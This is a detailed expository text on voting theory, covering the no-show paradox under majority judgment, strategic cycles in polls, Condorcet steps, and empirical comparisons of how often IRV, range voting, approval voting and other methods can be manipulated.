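Balinski and Laraki accept that only experience can show whether this will happen, and they say it hasn't so far. In their polls and experiments, many voters never gave anyone the top grade. Steven Brams objected that people risk little by being honest in an experiment.

Some evidence comes from a real decision in 2015, when the doctoral council of Paris-Dauphine University had one or possibly two fellowships to award. Sixteen members graded three candidates A, B or C, and 11 of them used the middle grade. But all 16 gave someone an A, and 12 of them also gave someone a C, so those 12 had no room to exaggerate the gap between their first and last choices. The ballots show that people will use a middle grade when something is at stake, but not that they will leave the ends of the scale unused.

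### When honest voters should have stayed home

A voter who can't gain by changing a grade may still gain by not voting. Suppose three voters have graded A and B, and then two more voters each give A a 5 and B a 4.

| Who votes | Grades for A | Grades for B | Majority-grades | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first three | 3, 3, 0 | 5, 2, 1 | A 3, B 2 | A |
| One newcomer joins | 5, 3, 3, 0 | 5, 4, 2, 1 | A 3, B 2 | A |
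| Both join | 5, 5, 3, 3, 0 | 5, 4, 4, 2, 1 | A 3, B 4 | B |

Both newcomers prefer A, but their votes elect B. Their two high grades for each candidate move the median up one place in each list. The next grade up is another 3 in A's list but a 4 in B's, so B wins. The gaps between grades near the median decide the result, regardless of which candidate the newcomers prefer.

*Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (Felsenthal, 2010) lists several related failures, three of which occur in this example. In the no-show paradox, a voter does better by staying home than by voting sincerely. In the twin paradox, a voter does better if someone with identical preferences stays home; here, the second newcomer's vote leaves the first worse off. The third failure occurs when districts are merged. If the first three voters form one district and the newcomers another, A wins both districts,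 but B wins the combined count of all five ballots.

Laslier gives a similar example about friends choosing a restaurant. If two latecomers rate both restaurants Excellent, majority judgment selects B, but if they rate both Acceptable, it selects A. People with no preference between the restaurants can therefore decide the choice by grading generously or strictly. In *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, Balinski dismisses Laslier's account of the method and its "supposed paradoxes" as very strange, but readers can verify the example by checking the medians.

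The no-show paradox also occurs in our electorate. If 21 of C's 25 supporters stay home, a majority of the remaining voters (40 of 79) give A a 5. A then beats B, with a majority grade of 5 to B's 4. C's supporters prefer A to B, so they get a better result by staying home than by voting honestly.

They would do even better by voting and exaggerating, since 11 of them can elect A by raising A's grade. More generally, between two candidates, giving the preferred one the top grade and the rival the bottom grade never does worse than abstaining. The paradox therefore mainly hurts honest voters, and it gives informed voters another reason to misreport.

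### Which methods avoid the paradox?

Laraki counts Felsenthal and Machover among the critics who object to majority judgment because it can produce the no-show paradox and may reject a Condorcet winner. He thinks it unfair to fault the method for failing to meet two incompatible criteria. Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method can produce the no-show paradox when there are at least four candidates and enough voters.

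That answers critics who demand both properties, but some other methods have one of them and majority judgment has neither. Condorcet methods always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists, though they are subject to the paradox. Range voting avoids the paradox but can fail to elect a Condorcet winner.

Voters can also get a better result under IRV by staying home. If everyone votes sincerely, IRV elects A, the last choice of B's 35 supporters. If 11 of those supporters stay home, B has 24 first places to C's 25 and is eliminated. B's remaining 24 ballots transfer to C, who beats A by 49 to 40.

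Methods that add points avoid the no-show paradox. A ballot that scores A above B adds to A's lead over B, so it can't turn a win for A into a win for B. Leads also add up across districts, so a candidate who wins every district must win overall. Balinski and Laraki prove that, among grading methods that meet their conditions, only those that add points always avoid the paradox. They reject these methods because exaggeration is so easy and because adding grades assumes that the steps between grades are equal. Anyone choosing a grading method therefore has to weigh two risks. Honest voters may get a worse result by voting than by staying home, or they may lose influence to voters who exaggerate.

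Balinski and Laraki think the first risk is negligible. They say the paradox is less likely under majority judgment than a tie under ordinary majority voting. *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, their later article, calls the paradox "as a practical matter impossible".

In a large election, one person's decision to vote hardly ever changes the result, so individual voters have good reason not to worry that voting will backfire. But one person's exaggeration hardly ever changes the result either. The case for resisting manipulation rests mostly on what groups can do, and turnout also varies by group. Bad weather or a long queue can keep 21 percent of voters at home without any planning. A fair comparison would apply the same standard to exaggeration and turnout.

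### Three grades instead of six

Balinski and Laraki also offer a remedy for people who still consider the paradox serious. They prove that it can't occur with three grades. Kemm (2023), in *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections*, gives a short version of the argument, with grades called positive, neutral and negative. Majority judgment then amounts to giving each candidate a score:

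- If the candidate has more positive grades than negative ones, the score is the number of positive grades.
- Otherwise, the score is minus the number of negative grades.

The highest score wins, and a further rule breaks ties. A voter who grades A above B must give A a positive or neutral grade and B a neutral or negative one. Adding this ballot can't reduce A's score or increase B's, so it can't turn a win for A into a win for B. With more than three grades, a voter can grade A above B while putting both above the middle grade or both below it, as the two newcomers did.

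In Kemm's example of the problem, 21 students use four grades to rate a high ropes course and a zoo. All but one prefer the ropes course, yet majority judgment chooses the zoo. If one of the ten enthusiastic students had not voted, the ropes course would have won.

Three grades don't fully solve the problem with merged districts. Kemm proves that a candidate who wins two districts also wins the combined vote if the candidate's scores in both are positive or both are negative. Without that condition, the result can change:

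| | A: positive, neutral, negative | B: positive, neutral, negative | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 4, 1, 0 | A, 5 to 4 |
| District 2 | 0, 7, 6 | 6, 0, 7 | A, −6 to −7 |
| Together | 5, 7, 6 | 10, 1, 7 | B, 10 to −6 |

A shorter scale also weakens the protection against exaggeration. The proof of partial strategy-proofness assumes that voters grade their preferred candidate higher, but with three grades and four candidates, every voter must give at least two candidates the same grade. Someone who grades A and B neutral but slightly prefers A may be able to both raise A's final grade and lower B's. Using three grades protects honest voters from the no-show paradox but gives some of them a new opportunity to misreport.

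### Other ways to break a tie

For each candidate, let p be the share of voters who grade the candidate above the majority-grade and q the share who grade the candidate below it. When two candidates have the same majority-grade, the usual tie-break depends only on the largest of their four shares. In 2021, Adrien Fabre proposed three alternatives that each calculate a value from a candidate's p and q, with the highest value winning. Kemm describes these alternatives for a three-grade scale, but they work for any number of grades.

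These rules can change the winner. If the first group in our electorate gives B a 3 instead of a 4, A and B tie with a majority-grade of 3. A then has a p of 0.40 and a q of 0.35, while B has a p of 0.35 and a q of 0.25.

| Tie-break | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share (majority judgment) | 0.40 above | 0.35 above | A |
| Difference, p − q | 0.05 | 0.10 | B |
| Relative share, (p − q) / (p + q) | 0.07 | 0.17 | B |
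| Normalised difference, (p − q) / (1 − p − q) | 0.20 | 0.25 | B |

Kemm prefers the original rule for public elections. He thinks the first two alternatives would encourage politicians to avoid offending anyone, and he considers the third less simple and easier to manipulate. All three are still partially strategy-proof because, like the original rule, they count only the grades above, at and below the majority-grade. But Balinski and Laraki's uniqueness theorem implies that changing the tie-break loses the full guarantee for polarised pairs. None of the alternatives would have helped the two newcomers, because A and B had different majority-grades and no tie-break applied.

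## Do cycles return when voters act strategically?

Range voting, approval voting and majority judgment can't produce a cycle in the count, but the voters' preferences can still contain one. When they do, a majority prefers another candidate to the winner, and under almost every well-known method that majority has enough votes to elect that candidate.

### How a majority can overturn any winner

*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) defines a property called conditional majority determination. A voting method has this property if any majority of voters who know how everyone else is voting can elect whichever candidate they like. For most methods, it is easy to see how such a majority could elect a given candidate.

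| Method | What the majority does | Why X wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Votes for X | X has more than half the votes |
| IRV | Ranks X first | X has a majority in the first round |
| Condorcet methods | Rank X first | X beats every rival head to head |
| Approval voting | Approves only X | Fewer than half can approve any rival |
| Range voting | Gives X the top score and the rest 0 | Fewer than half can give a rival any points |
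| Majority judgment | Gives X the top grade and the rest the bottom one | X's majority-grade is the highest and every rival's is the lowest |
| STAR | Scores as in range voting | X has the highest total and then wins the runoff |

Under the Borda count, a majority may not be able to elect X just by ranking X first. Sincere Borda ballots elect B in our electorate, and B would still win by 135 points to 130 if all 65 voters who prefer A to B ranked the candidates A, B, C. But B's 35 supporters rank them B, C, A, and 35 of the 65 can cancel those ballots by voting the reverse, A, C, B, since each pair of opposite ballots gives every candidate two points. A then wins with 130 points to B's 100 and C's 70 if the other 30 rank the candidates A, B, C. A majority can always cancel the minority's ballots this way and have at least one ballot left to put its candidate ahead.

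So, leaving exact ties aside, if there is no Condorcet winner, then under each of these methods some group of voters can gain by misreporting. The same argument applies to the new winner, because it depends on voters' true preferences and holds whatever ballots the others have cast. In our electorate, 60 voters can replace A with C, then 75 can replace C with B, and then 65 can replace B with A.

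A method can prevent cycles from returning by denying majorities this power. Under anti-plurality, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes against wins. Suppose 48 voters rank A, B, C, 49 rank B, C, A, and 3 rank C, A, B. These preferences form a cycle, and B wins with only 3 votes against. The 51 voters who prefer A to B can't elect A, who has 49 votes against, because they don't have enough votes to put both B and C above 49. The serious drawback of this method is that a majority can't be sure of electing even its shared favourite.

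The argument also requires a majority of all voters, not just of those with a preference between the two candidates. In the Minneapolis cycle of 2021, the largest of the three majorities was 4,324 voters, less than half of the at least 8,915 people who voted. Unless some voters had preferences they left off their ballots, none of the three majorities was large enough to guarantee that it could impose its choice.

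### Polls that never settle

A cycle can affect voters even if they only respond to opinion polls and never organise. Suppose our 100 voters use approval voting and follow the leader rule. Each voter approves every candidate they prefer to the expected winner, and also approves the expected winner if they prefer that candidate to the expected runner-up. They first expect B to win and A to finish second, and each poll then sets their expectations for the next.

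| Poll | Expected first, second | The 40 approve | The 35 approve | The 25 approve | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A | A | B | C, A | 65 | 35 | 25 |
| 2 | A, B | A | B, C | C, A | 65 | 35 | 60 |
| 3 | A, C | A | B, C | C | 40 | 35 | 60 |
| 4 | C, A | A, B | B, C | C | 40 | 75 | 60 |
| 5 | B, C | A, B | B | C, A | 65 | 75 | 25 |

After the fifth poll, voters again expect B first and A second, so the sixth poll repeats the first. Every ballot is sincere, and every poll has a clear winner. The cycle now comes from how voters react to each result. If the election came after one or two polls and voters repeated their latest answers, A would win. C would win after three polls, and B would win after four or five.

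A different starting point wouldn't prevent the cycle. Five of the six possible pairs of leader and runner-up are already in the table. From the sixth, with C ahead of B, the next poll puts B first with 75 and A second with 40, which leads back to the first row. Range voters following the same rule would go through the same sequence.

Laslier concludes that without a Condorcet winner, any announced winner will lose to a candidate whom a majority prefers. In our example this can take two polls. A still wins the second poll because C's 25 supporters think B is the main threat and approve A to stop B. They stop approving A only when they see that C has moved into second place.

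Real voters don't all react at once, but Kloeckner (2022), in *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting*, proves that such a cycle continues if a large enough share of them respond to each poll and the cycle never relies on a tie. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, simulated three-candidate elections in which only some voters responded to each poll, and those voters also considered earlier polls. Approval polls settled in 99.97 percent of cases with a Condorcet winner, but in only 19.3 percent of cases without one.

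### When there is a Condorcet winner

Benham's electorate, by contrast, has B as its Condorcet winner, with 45 voters ranking A > B > C, 36 ranking B > C > A, and 19 ranking C > B > A. If voters start from the bad result in which C came first and A second, and then follow the leader rule, the polls soon settle.

| Expected first, second | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A | 45 | 81 | 55 |
| B, C | 45 | 81 | 19 |
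| B, A | 45 | 55 | 19 |

The last row matches the expectations that produced it, so voters have no reason to change their votes again. Its numbers are also head-to-head results: 55 voters prefer B to A, 45 prefer A to B, and 19 prefer C to B.

Laslier proves that, if there are no ties, the leader at any such resting point, or equilibrium, is the Condorcet winner. Under the leader rule, each voter approves exactly one of the top two candidates, so the two candidates' totals add up to the number of voters. The leader therefore has approval from more than half the voters, and every other candidate has approval from fewer than half. Voters approve a trailing candidate exactly when they prefer that candidate to the leader, so fewer than half prefer any given rival to the leader.

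Conversely, if there is a Condorcet winner, and one rival does better against that candidate than all the others do, there is exactly one equilibrium, and it elects the Condorcet winner. Without a Condorcet winner, an equilibrium is possible only if candidates tie for first or second place.

These results assume a large electorate with strict preferences, where everyone has the same expectations and votes strategically. They also depend on the source of uncertainty. In Laslier's model the recording of votes is uncertain, while Durand and colleagues assume that turnout is. They prove that approval voting with three candidates still has an equilibrium that elects the Condorcet winner, but it may have other equilibria. Counting only equilibria that don't depend on strength of preference, they found one that elects somebody else in just 0.1 percent of the simulated electorates that had a Condorcet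 winner. When they simulated repeated polls, the Condorcet winner won 99.96 percent of the time under approval voting and 66.1 percent under plurality.

### Condorcet winners who still lose

A good equilibrium is of little use if the polls never reach it. Kloeckner constructs an electorate of 6,131 voters in which a candidate W narrowly beats each of three rivals, X, Y and Z. The rivals form a cycle, with majorities of about two-thirds preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. All voters use the leader rule.

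| Expected first, second | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, W | 3,111 | 3,020 | 2,009 | 4,027 |
| Z, W | 3,105 | 2,104 | 4,113 | 3,026 |
| Y, W | 3,118 | 4,122 | 3,013 | 2,018 |

The third poll puts X first and W second, so the sequence starts again. A majority approves W in every poll, but W always finishes second because another rival has a larger majority over the current leader. More than two-thirds of the possible starting points lead into this cycle.

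Such cases seem to be rare. Kloeckner proves that the polls always settle on the Condorcet winner if there are only three candidates, or if voters and candidates lie on a line and voters prefer whoever is closer. In simulations with six candidates, polls could fail to settle on an existing Condorcet winner in 1.3 percent of electorates with random rankings, and in about 0.2 percent when voters' opinions varied in two or three dimensions.

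Failures become much more common if voters refuse to approve candidates below a personal minimum. With positions on a line, the ordinary leader rule never fails, but adding this minimum raises the failure rate to 15 percent. A small example shows why. Three voters rank A, B, C and three rank B, A, C. One voter likes only A, and five like only C. If the first six approve both A and B, the result is A 7, B 6, C 5. C then looks beaten, so those six approve only their favourite in the next poll, and C wins with 5 votes to A's 4 and B's 3. They then approve both again, and the pattern repeats. C wins every second poll, although seven of the twelve voters put C last or joint last.

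It also matters that the leader rule puts the approval cutoff right next to the leader. Smith describes a six-candidate election in which voters instead put it halfway between the two front-runners. The Condorcet winner, who would also win under sincere range voting, gets about 51 percent approval in each poll but never wins, while the other five candidates take turns in the top two places.

Laslier's result does not apply when voters know one another's preferences exactly, as they may in a small group. *Approval Voting: Three Examples* (De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier, 2005) considers three voters who value four candidates as follows.

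| Voter | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

W is everyone's second choice and the Condorcet winner, beating each rival by two votes to one. Suppose each voter rules out any ballot that is never better than some other ballot and is sometimes worse, assumes the others have done the same, and repeats the process until no more ballots can be ruled out. All three voters end up approving only their favourite, so W gets no votes. This result counts against approval voting as a way of finding Condorcet winners, but the voters have little reason to regret it, because a lottery among X, Y and Z is worth an average of 3.67 to each of them, compared with 3 for W.

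In another of the three examples, which is harder to dismiss, one voter's best ballot approves their first and third choices but not their second, and the Condorcet winner has only a 1 in 64 chance of winning. Under plurality, the same preferences produce only one stable outcome, in which the Condorcet winner is certain to win. Adding pairs of voters with opposite preferences extends the example to any odd number of voters from three upwards. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and Pimienta (2014), in *Counterexamples on the Superiority of Approval versus Plurality*, found a similar contrast with only three candidates. These examples show that strategic approval voting does not always elect a Condorcet winner, but they are weaker evidence about public elections, where nobody knows the other voters' preferences so precisely.

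### Adding a Condorcet step

Officials could modify any method to elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise count as usual. Black's rule does this with the Borda count. Call an election "safe" if no group can gain by misreporting when everyone else is sincere. Green-Armytage and colleagues and, independently, Durand, Mathieu and Noirie (2016), in *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?*, prove that this change never makes a safe election unsafe if the original method has conditional majority determination. This holds even though voters could bury a Condorcet winner to create a false cycle.

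Suppose W wins under the original method and the election is safe.

1. For any rival D, at most half the voters prefer D to W. A larger group could have elected D.
2. No rival is therefore a Condorcet winner, so W still wins after we add the step.
3. Now suppose some voters who prefer D to W misreport to elect D. The other voters, at least half of the total, still don't rank D above W. D therefore can't become the Condorcet winner.
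4. D could win only if there were no Condorcet winner and the original method elected D. But then the same ballots would have elected D without the extra step, and the election would not have been safe.

A Condorcet step can also make an unsafe election safe. In the earlier range-voting example, 40 voters defeated a majority of 60 by lowering A's score to 0. With the Condorcet step, those 40 voters cannot change the result, because the 60 still score A higher.

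In other elections, the Condorcet step only changes who can gain from strategic voting. In the version of our electorate where B's 35 supporters score A at 1 and C at 0, A is the Condorcet winner. Range voting elects B by 360 to 310, but 13 of A's 40 supporters can make A win by lowering B from 4 to 0. With a Condorcet step, A wins if everyone votes sincerely, but B's supporters can create a false cycle and make B win by swapping their scores for A and C. Both methods are equally unsafe by the theorem's standard, although range voting is open to manipulation by the majority that prefers A to B, and the method with the Condorcet step by the minority that prefers B to A.

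For IRV with three candidates, Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that adding a step to elect the Condorcet winner, if there is one, doesn't change which elections are safe from strategic voting. If IRV would eliminate the Condorcet winner in the first round, the added step elects that candidate instead. But voters who prefer the IRV winner can then bury the Condorcet winner below the third candidate and restore the original result. With more candidates, the step can help even IRV, although Durand, Mathieu and Noirie prove this with an example that has 17 candidates.

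When voters can rate candidates equally, "Condorcet winner" has to mean someone whom more than half of all voters prefer to each rival. It isn't enough to lead among those who have a preference. Durand, Mathieu and Noirie give an example with five voters:

- A, B, C
- A and C equal, then B
- B, then A and C equal
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

The rule elects A unless a majority of all five voters prefers another candidate to each rival. A wins, and no voter can get a result they prefer by changing their ballot. If the rule also elected any candidate who leads each rival, even without a majority of all five, the fourth voter, who prefers C to A, could gain by ranking C above B. C would then lead B by 3 to 2 and A by 2 to 1, so C would win.

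Range, approval and majority judgment have the property the theorem requires, so its guarantee covers them too. Officials could check for a Condorcet winner using range ballots with enough steps, but under approval voting, voters would also have to rank the candidates to make this check possible.

Advocates of rated methods would give up a good deal in exchange, because strong preferences could no longer defeat a Condorcet winner and the result could again depend on which other candidates are standing. With our original 100 voters, range voting with a Condorcet step elects B because there is a cycle. If C withdrew and nobody changed a score, A would become the Condorcet winner and win.

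The first loss is smaller than it looks, because the step takes away only victories that a majority willing to exaggerate could have prevented. Whenever a rated method rejects a Condorcet winner, a majority prefers that candidate to the one who won and could have elected them by exaggerating its ratings. Supporters of range voting can fairly answer that majorities are often unwilling to exaggerate, especially when their preference is weak, and that the minority's stronger feelings would then have decided the election.

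The step doesn't stop polls from cycling either. In Kloeckner's example, 150 voters rank A, B, C, 102 rank B, C, A, 101 rank C, A, B, and 100 rank B, A, C, so A is the Condorcet winner. Voters rank their second choice last whenever the latest poll shows that candidate as the Condorcet winner, and otherwise vote sincerely. After a sincere poll, 201 voters rank A last, which makes B the Condorcet winner on the ballots. A's 150 supporters then rank B last while everyone else returns to a sincere ballot, and A wins again. The two candidates keep alternating for as long as the polls continue.

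## Which methods can be manipulated most often?

Every usable method lets some group of voters gain by misreporting their preferences in some election, but such opportunities are far more common under some methods than others. To compare methods, researchers take thousands of sets of preferences and check whether each election is manipulable, meaning that some group could gain by misreporting while everyone else voted sincerely. A method's manipulation rate is the share of elections that are manipulable.

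The rate measures how often a group of voters could manipulate the result, assuming that the group can be any size, knows every other ballot and coordinates perfectly, and that no other voters respond. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, therefore interpret it as a measure of regret after a sincere election, not as a forecast of strategic voting.

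The version of our electorate in which A is the Condorcet winner illustrates what the rate counts. Here, 40 voters score A, B and C at 5, 4 and 0, another 35 score them at 1, 5 and 0, and the last 25 score them at 3, 1 and 5.

| Method | Sincere winner | Who could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, IRV, minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | A | Nobody |
| Borda count | A | 31 of B's 35 supporters, by ranking A last |
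| STAR | A | 31 of B's 35 supporters, by lowering A to 0 and raising C to 5 |
| Approval voting (3 or more) | B | 11 of A's 40 supporters, by approving only A |
| Range voting | B | 13 of A's 40 supporters, by lowering B to 0 |
| Majority judgment | B | 25 of A's 40 supporters, by lowering B to 0 |

The election counts as manipulable under the last five methods, but the opportunities differ. Under the Borda count and STAR, a minority can defeat the Condorcet winner. Under the other three, members of the majority that prefers A can elect A. Approval voting, range voting and majority judgment always allow a majority to replace the winner with a candidate it prefers, so every election in which they reject a Condorcet winner adds to their manipulation rate. These cases don't show that a few voters can change the result by voting strategically, but someone who thinks a strong minority should sometimes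 prevail may still want to count them, since the majority can take the minority's victory away.

### Turning rankings into ratings

A study that compares rated and ranked methods needs ratings and rankings from the same voters, and real ballots seldom record both. Researchers can derive a ranking from a voter's ratings if they decide how to treat ties, but to derive ratings from a ranking, they have to assume how far apart the voter considers the candidates.

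Suppose we knew only the rankings in this electorate and spaced each voter's scores evenly, at 5, 2.5 and 0. A would then win under range voting with 350 points to B's 275, and 31 of B's supporters could elect B by lowering A to 0. With the real scores, it is A's supporters who can manipulate the election, not B's. In other elections, the invented scores could create an opportunity to manipulate the result or remove one.

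Researchers also have to decide whether to assume that sincere voters use the whole scale. If those voters don't, a group that exaggerates can move the totals much further.

### German survey ratings

Green-Armytage and colleagues used 610 Politbarometer surveys from 1977 to 2008, in which Germans rated leading politicians on a numerical scale. They treated every set of three politicians in a survey as an election, which gave them 126,637 elections. When a respondent rated two politicians equally, the researchers split the vote between the two possible orders. They assumed that sincere approval voters would approve each politician they rated at or above their own average for the three.

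They also measured utilitarian efficiency, the share of elections in which sincere voting elects the candidate with the highest total utility. To do this, they treated the survey ratings as utilities.

| Method | Elections that no group could manipulate | Utilitarian efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| IRV | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| IRV with a Condorcet step | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Minimax | 84.6% | 95.2% |
| Plurality | 77.5% | 90.3% |
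| Black's rule | 76.9% | 95.2% |
| Approval voting | 71.9% | 95.4% |
| Range voting, scores stretched | 70.3% | 95.5% |
| Borda count | 62.3% | 95.4% |
| Range voting, scores as given | 18.1% | 100% |

The minimax figures also apply to ranked pairs and Schulze. The study didn't test majority judgment or STAR.

Range voting has two rows because the researchers counted the ratings once as respondents gave them and once after stretching each respondent's ratings to fill the scale. Stretching cuts the share of manipulable elections from 82 to 30 percent, because voters who already use both ends of the scale have less room to exaggerate. It also removes nearly all of range voting's advantage in efficiency. Range voting scores 100 percent on the original ratings by definition, since it elects the candidate with the highest total rating and the study defines that candidate as best. After stretching,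 it elects the best candidate only 0.3 percentage points more often than minimax.

These figures are a strong reason not to choose range voting for its efficiency if voters are likely to be strategic. Switching from IRV with a Condorcet step to stretched range voting would improve efficiency by about a third of a percentage point and make about 28 percent more of the elections manipulable. Green-Armytage and colleagues would still consider range voting for a group that can rely on its members to vote honestly, such as close friends choosing a restaurant.

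The researchers repeated the comparison with American survey ratings and four mathematical models. Apart from drawing a ballot at random, IRV and its Condorcet version were the hardest methods to manipulate in both surveys and two of the models. In a model with all candidates on one line, another method was harder to manipulate. When every ranking was equally likely, many methods were manipulable almost every time.

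### American ballots and film ratings

Durand uses ballots from 162 American elections held under IRV and Netflix customers' one-to-five-star ratings of 2,243 sets of films, treating each set as the candidates in an election. Both collections include contests with 3 to 11 candidates. Durand makes small random adjustments to break ties and complete partial rankings, and creates several versions of each contest to account for the effect of chance.

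*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) reports that IRV was safe from manipulation in about 96 percent of the cases in each collection. In an earlier round of tests on the same data, which also included the rated methods, approval voting, range voting and STAR were among the easiest methods to manipulate, with rates above 59 percent for the American elections and above 93 percent for the films. Majority judgment was easier to manipulate than plurality, but harder than those three in at least one of the collections. Minimax and Schulze fell between IRV and plurality.

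Strategic groups also had a wider choice of winners under the rated methods. Of the ten losing films in each 11-film contest, they could have elected an average of about 0.3 under IRV, five under Schulze and eight under majority judgment. Under approval voting, range voting and STAR, they could have elected almost any film.

The American ballots are a poor test of rated methods because they contain only rankings. The tests gave each candidate a point for every rival ranked lower, then rescaled the points to fill the range. When ballots are complete, these scores are equivalent to Borda points, so sincere range voting gives the same result as the Borda count. Majority judgment then compares median positions on the ballot instead of verbal grades. Voters cast these ballots under IRV, so the ballots of any who voted strategically may misrepresent their preferences.

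The Netflix ratings are real, but they were not stretched to fill the scale. This makes range voting look worse, for the same reason as in the German surveys. People also tend to rate films they chose to watch, while voters have to judge candidates they would never have chosen.

How often a group can manipulate STAR depends heavily on the type of strategy. A group that gave its candidate the top score and everyone else the lowest never succeeded in the American elections, but this strategy worked in 80 percent of the film contests. To manipulate STAR in the American elections, groups needed a more elaborate strategy, such as helping a weak opponent into the runoff.

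### Why majority judgment's inventors reach a different result

Balinski and Laraki estimated manipulability by drawing repeated samples from French ballots, and their results favour majority judgment. Their study had an important advantage over the American tests because its voters had actually graded the candidates in words. Many of those voters had left the top grades unused, so a group could raise a candidate's average substantially but often could not change the median.

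How often a method can be manipulated also depends on how many voters exaggerate. Majority judgment offers the most protection when only voters with strong preferences exaggerate, but the coalition tests assume that everyone who prefers the new winner joins in, even those with a mild preference.

Majority judgment is probably harder to manipulate than range voting when voters use real grades and only some of them exaggerate. But if a whole camp coordinates, majority judgment offers far less protection against manipulation than IRV. Comparing the methods directly would require ballots from a real election in which the same people both graded and ranked the candidates.

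### Why IRV is hard to manipulate

IRV's low rate is surprising at first, because the method can reject a Condorcet winner and even penalise a candidate for gaining support. Durand explains the low rate with the idea of a super Condorcet winner, a Condorcet winner who also gets more than a third of the first places in every group of three candidates that includes them, more than a quarter in every such group of four, and so on.

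In the electorate at the start of this section, A is a super Condorcet winner, with 65 votes against B, 75 against C, and 40 first places out of 100 when all three stand. IRV elects any such candidate, and no group can prevent it:

1. Suppose a group wants to replace A with B. At some point, IRV must eliminate A while B is still in the race.
2. If *k* candidates remain at that point, more than 1/*k* of the voters sincerely prefer A to all the others, including B.
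3. Those voters have no reason to join a group that wants to elect B, so their ballots still count for A.
4. A therefore has more than an average share of the votes and can't be in last place.

The group can't take votes from A by rearranging its own ballots, but under minimax or the Borda count it can hurt A by ranking A last.

Durand found a super Condorcet winner in 96 percent of the American cases and 94 percent of the film cases. Cases with such a winner account for over 99 percent of the American cases in which IRV was safe, and 98 percent of the film cases in which it was safe.

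Durand also used the perturbed-culture model to work out how much agreement among voters each method needs to resist manipulation. In this model, a share θ of voters adopts one favoured ranking and the rest choose rankings at random. Take plurality with three candidates. If θ is 10 percent, the leader expects 40 percent of first places (the favoured 10 plus a third of the other 90). But 45 percent of voters prefer any given rival to the leader, so they can elect that rival by all voting for them. If θ is 20 percent, the leader expects about 47 percent of first places and only 40 percent of voters prefer the rival, too few to elect them.

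In a large electorate, manipulation is almost always possible when θ is below a critical value and almost never possible when θ is above it. Durand calls this abrupt change a phase transition, by analogy with a metal that suddenly loses its magnetism when heated. He later calculated the critical value for all the standard ranked methods.

| Method | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
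| IRV | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-round runoff | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Black's rule | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Borda count | 25% | 50% | 73% |

For IRV, any agreement at all is enough, because the favoured candidate's share of first places is then above average in every possible round.

The model is crude, but its prediction can be tested against real data. With five candidates, its order of methods closely matched the order in both the American and the Netflix data, except for two less common methods, Bucklin and Coombs.

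This comparison leaves out approval voting, range voting, majority judgment and STAR, and the model produces only rankings. We can extend it to range voting by assuming that sincere voters space their scores evenly. The critical values are then the same as for the Borda count, but real voters may space theirs quite differently.

IRV's protection depends on some agreement among voters. De Panafieu and colleagues calculated that in very large electorates where every ranking is equally likely, voters can manipulate IRV 17 percent of the time with three candidates, 50 percent with five and 88 percent with ten. Most other methods studied this way, including minimax and the Borda count, approach 100 percent. Our original electorate, with its majority cycle, has no super Condorcet winner, and voters could manipulate IRV there too.

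### Manipulating with limited information

Real voters don't know everyone else's ballot. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) tested how well a single voter could manipulate an election with partial information. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples, to choose a ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network was given one voter's utilities and one type of information about the election, such as each candidate's number of first-place votes or the winner of each head-to-head contest.

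The study covered eight ranked methods and no rated ones. The Borda count was easy to exploit. Minimax and Split Cycle, a related Condorcet method, were the most resistant overall. When voters preferred candidates closer to them in a two-dimensional space, even the best networks couldn't gain by manipulating either method.

IRV was fairly hard for the networks to manipulate, although a fully informed voter could gain more under it than under some of the other methods. In some cases, a network given only the sincere winner under IRV gained 30 to 40 percent of what a fully informed voter could. Under minimax, a network given the same information gained almost nothing or did worse than an honest voter.

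These results seem to contradict the coalition studies, in which IRV does better than minimax. But one voter can change the outcome only when the election is extremely close, while a coalition can overcome a large lead. The coalition studies are therefore more relevant to a mayoral election, and the results of Holliday and colleagues are more relevant to a committee.

Most of these studies also assume that everyone else votes sincerely. Eggers and Nowacki's *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there* dropped that assumption and allowed voters to be uncertain about the result, but it compared only IRV and plurality. *Probability of casting a pivotal vote in an instant runoff voting election* found in simulations that one ballot was about as likely to decide the winner under IRV as under plurality. IRV may therefore give individual voters about as many chances to affect a close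 result as plurality does, even if organised groups have far fewer opportunities.

### Does range voting still elect better candidates?

A method that is easy to manipulate may still be worth using if it elects better candidates. Smith makes this case for range voting with simulations of Bayesian regret, the average loss in total utility. He tried 144 combinations of settings, with 5 to 200 voters and 2 to 5 candidates. Utilities were random in some settings and depended on how far voters and candidates agreed about issues in others. Range voting had the lowest regret in all 144 combinations, whether voters were honest or strategic.

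One of these settings has 20 voters and five candidates, with each utility drawn at random between 0 and 1. Smith assumes that strategic range voters use only the extreme scores, so they get the same result as under approval voting.

| Method | Regret, honest voters | Regret, strategic voters |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Approval voting | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Borda count | 0.13 | 0.70 |
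| A Condorcet method | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| IRV | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Plurality | 0.49 | 0.92 |

Choosing a winner at random has a regret of 1.50.
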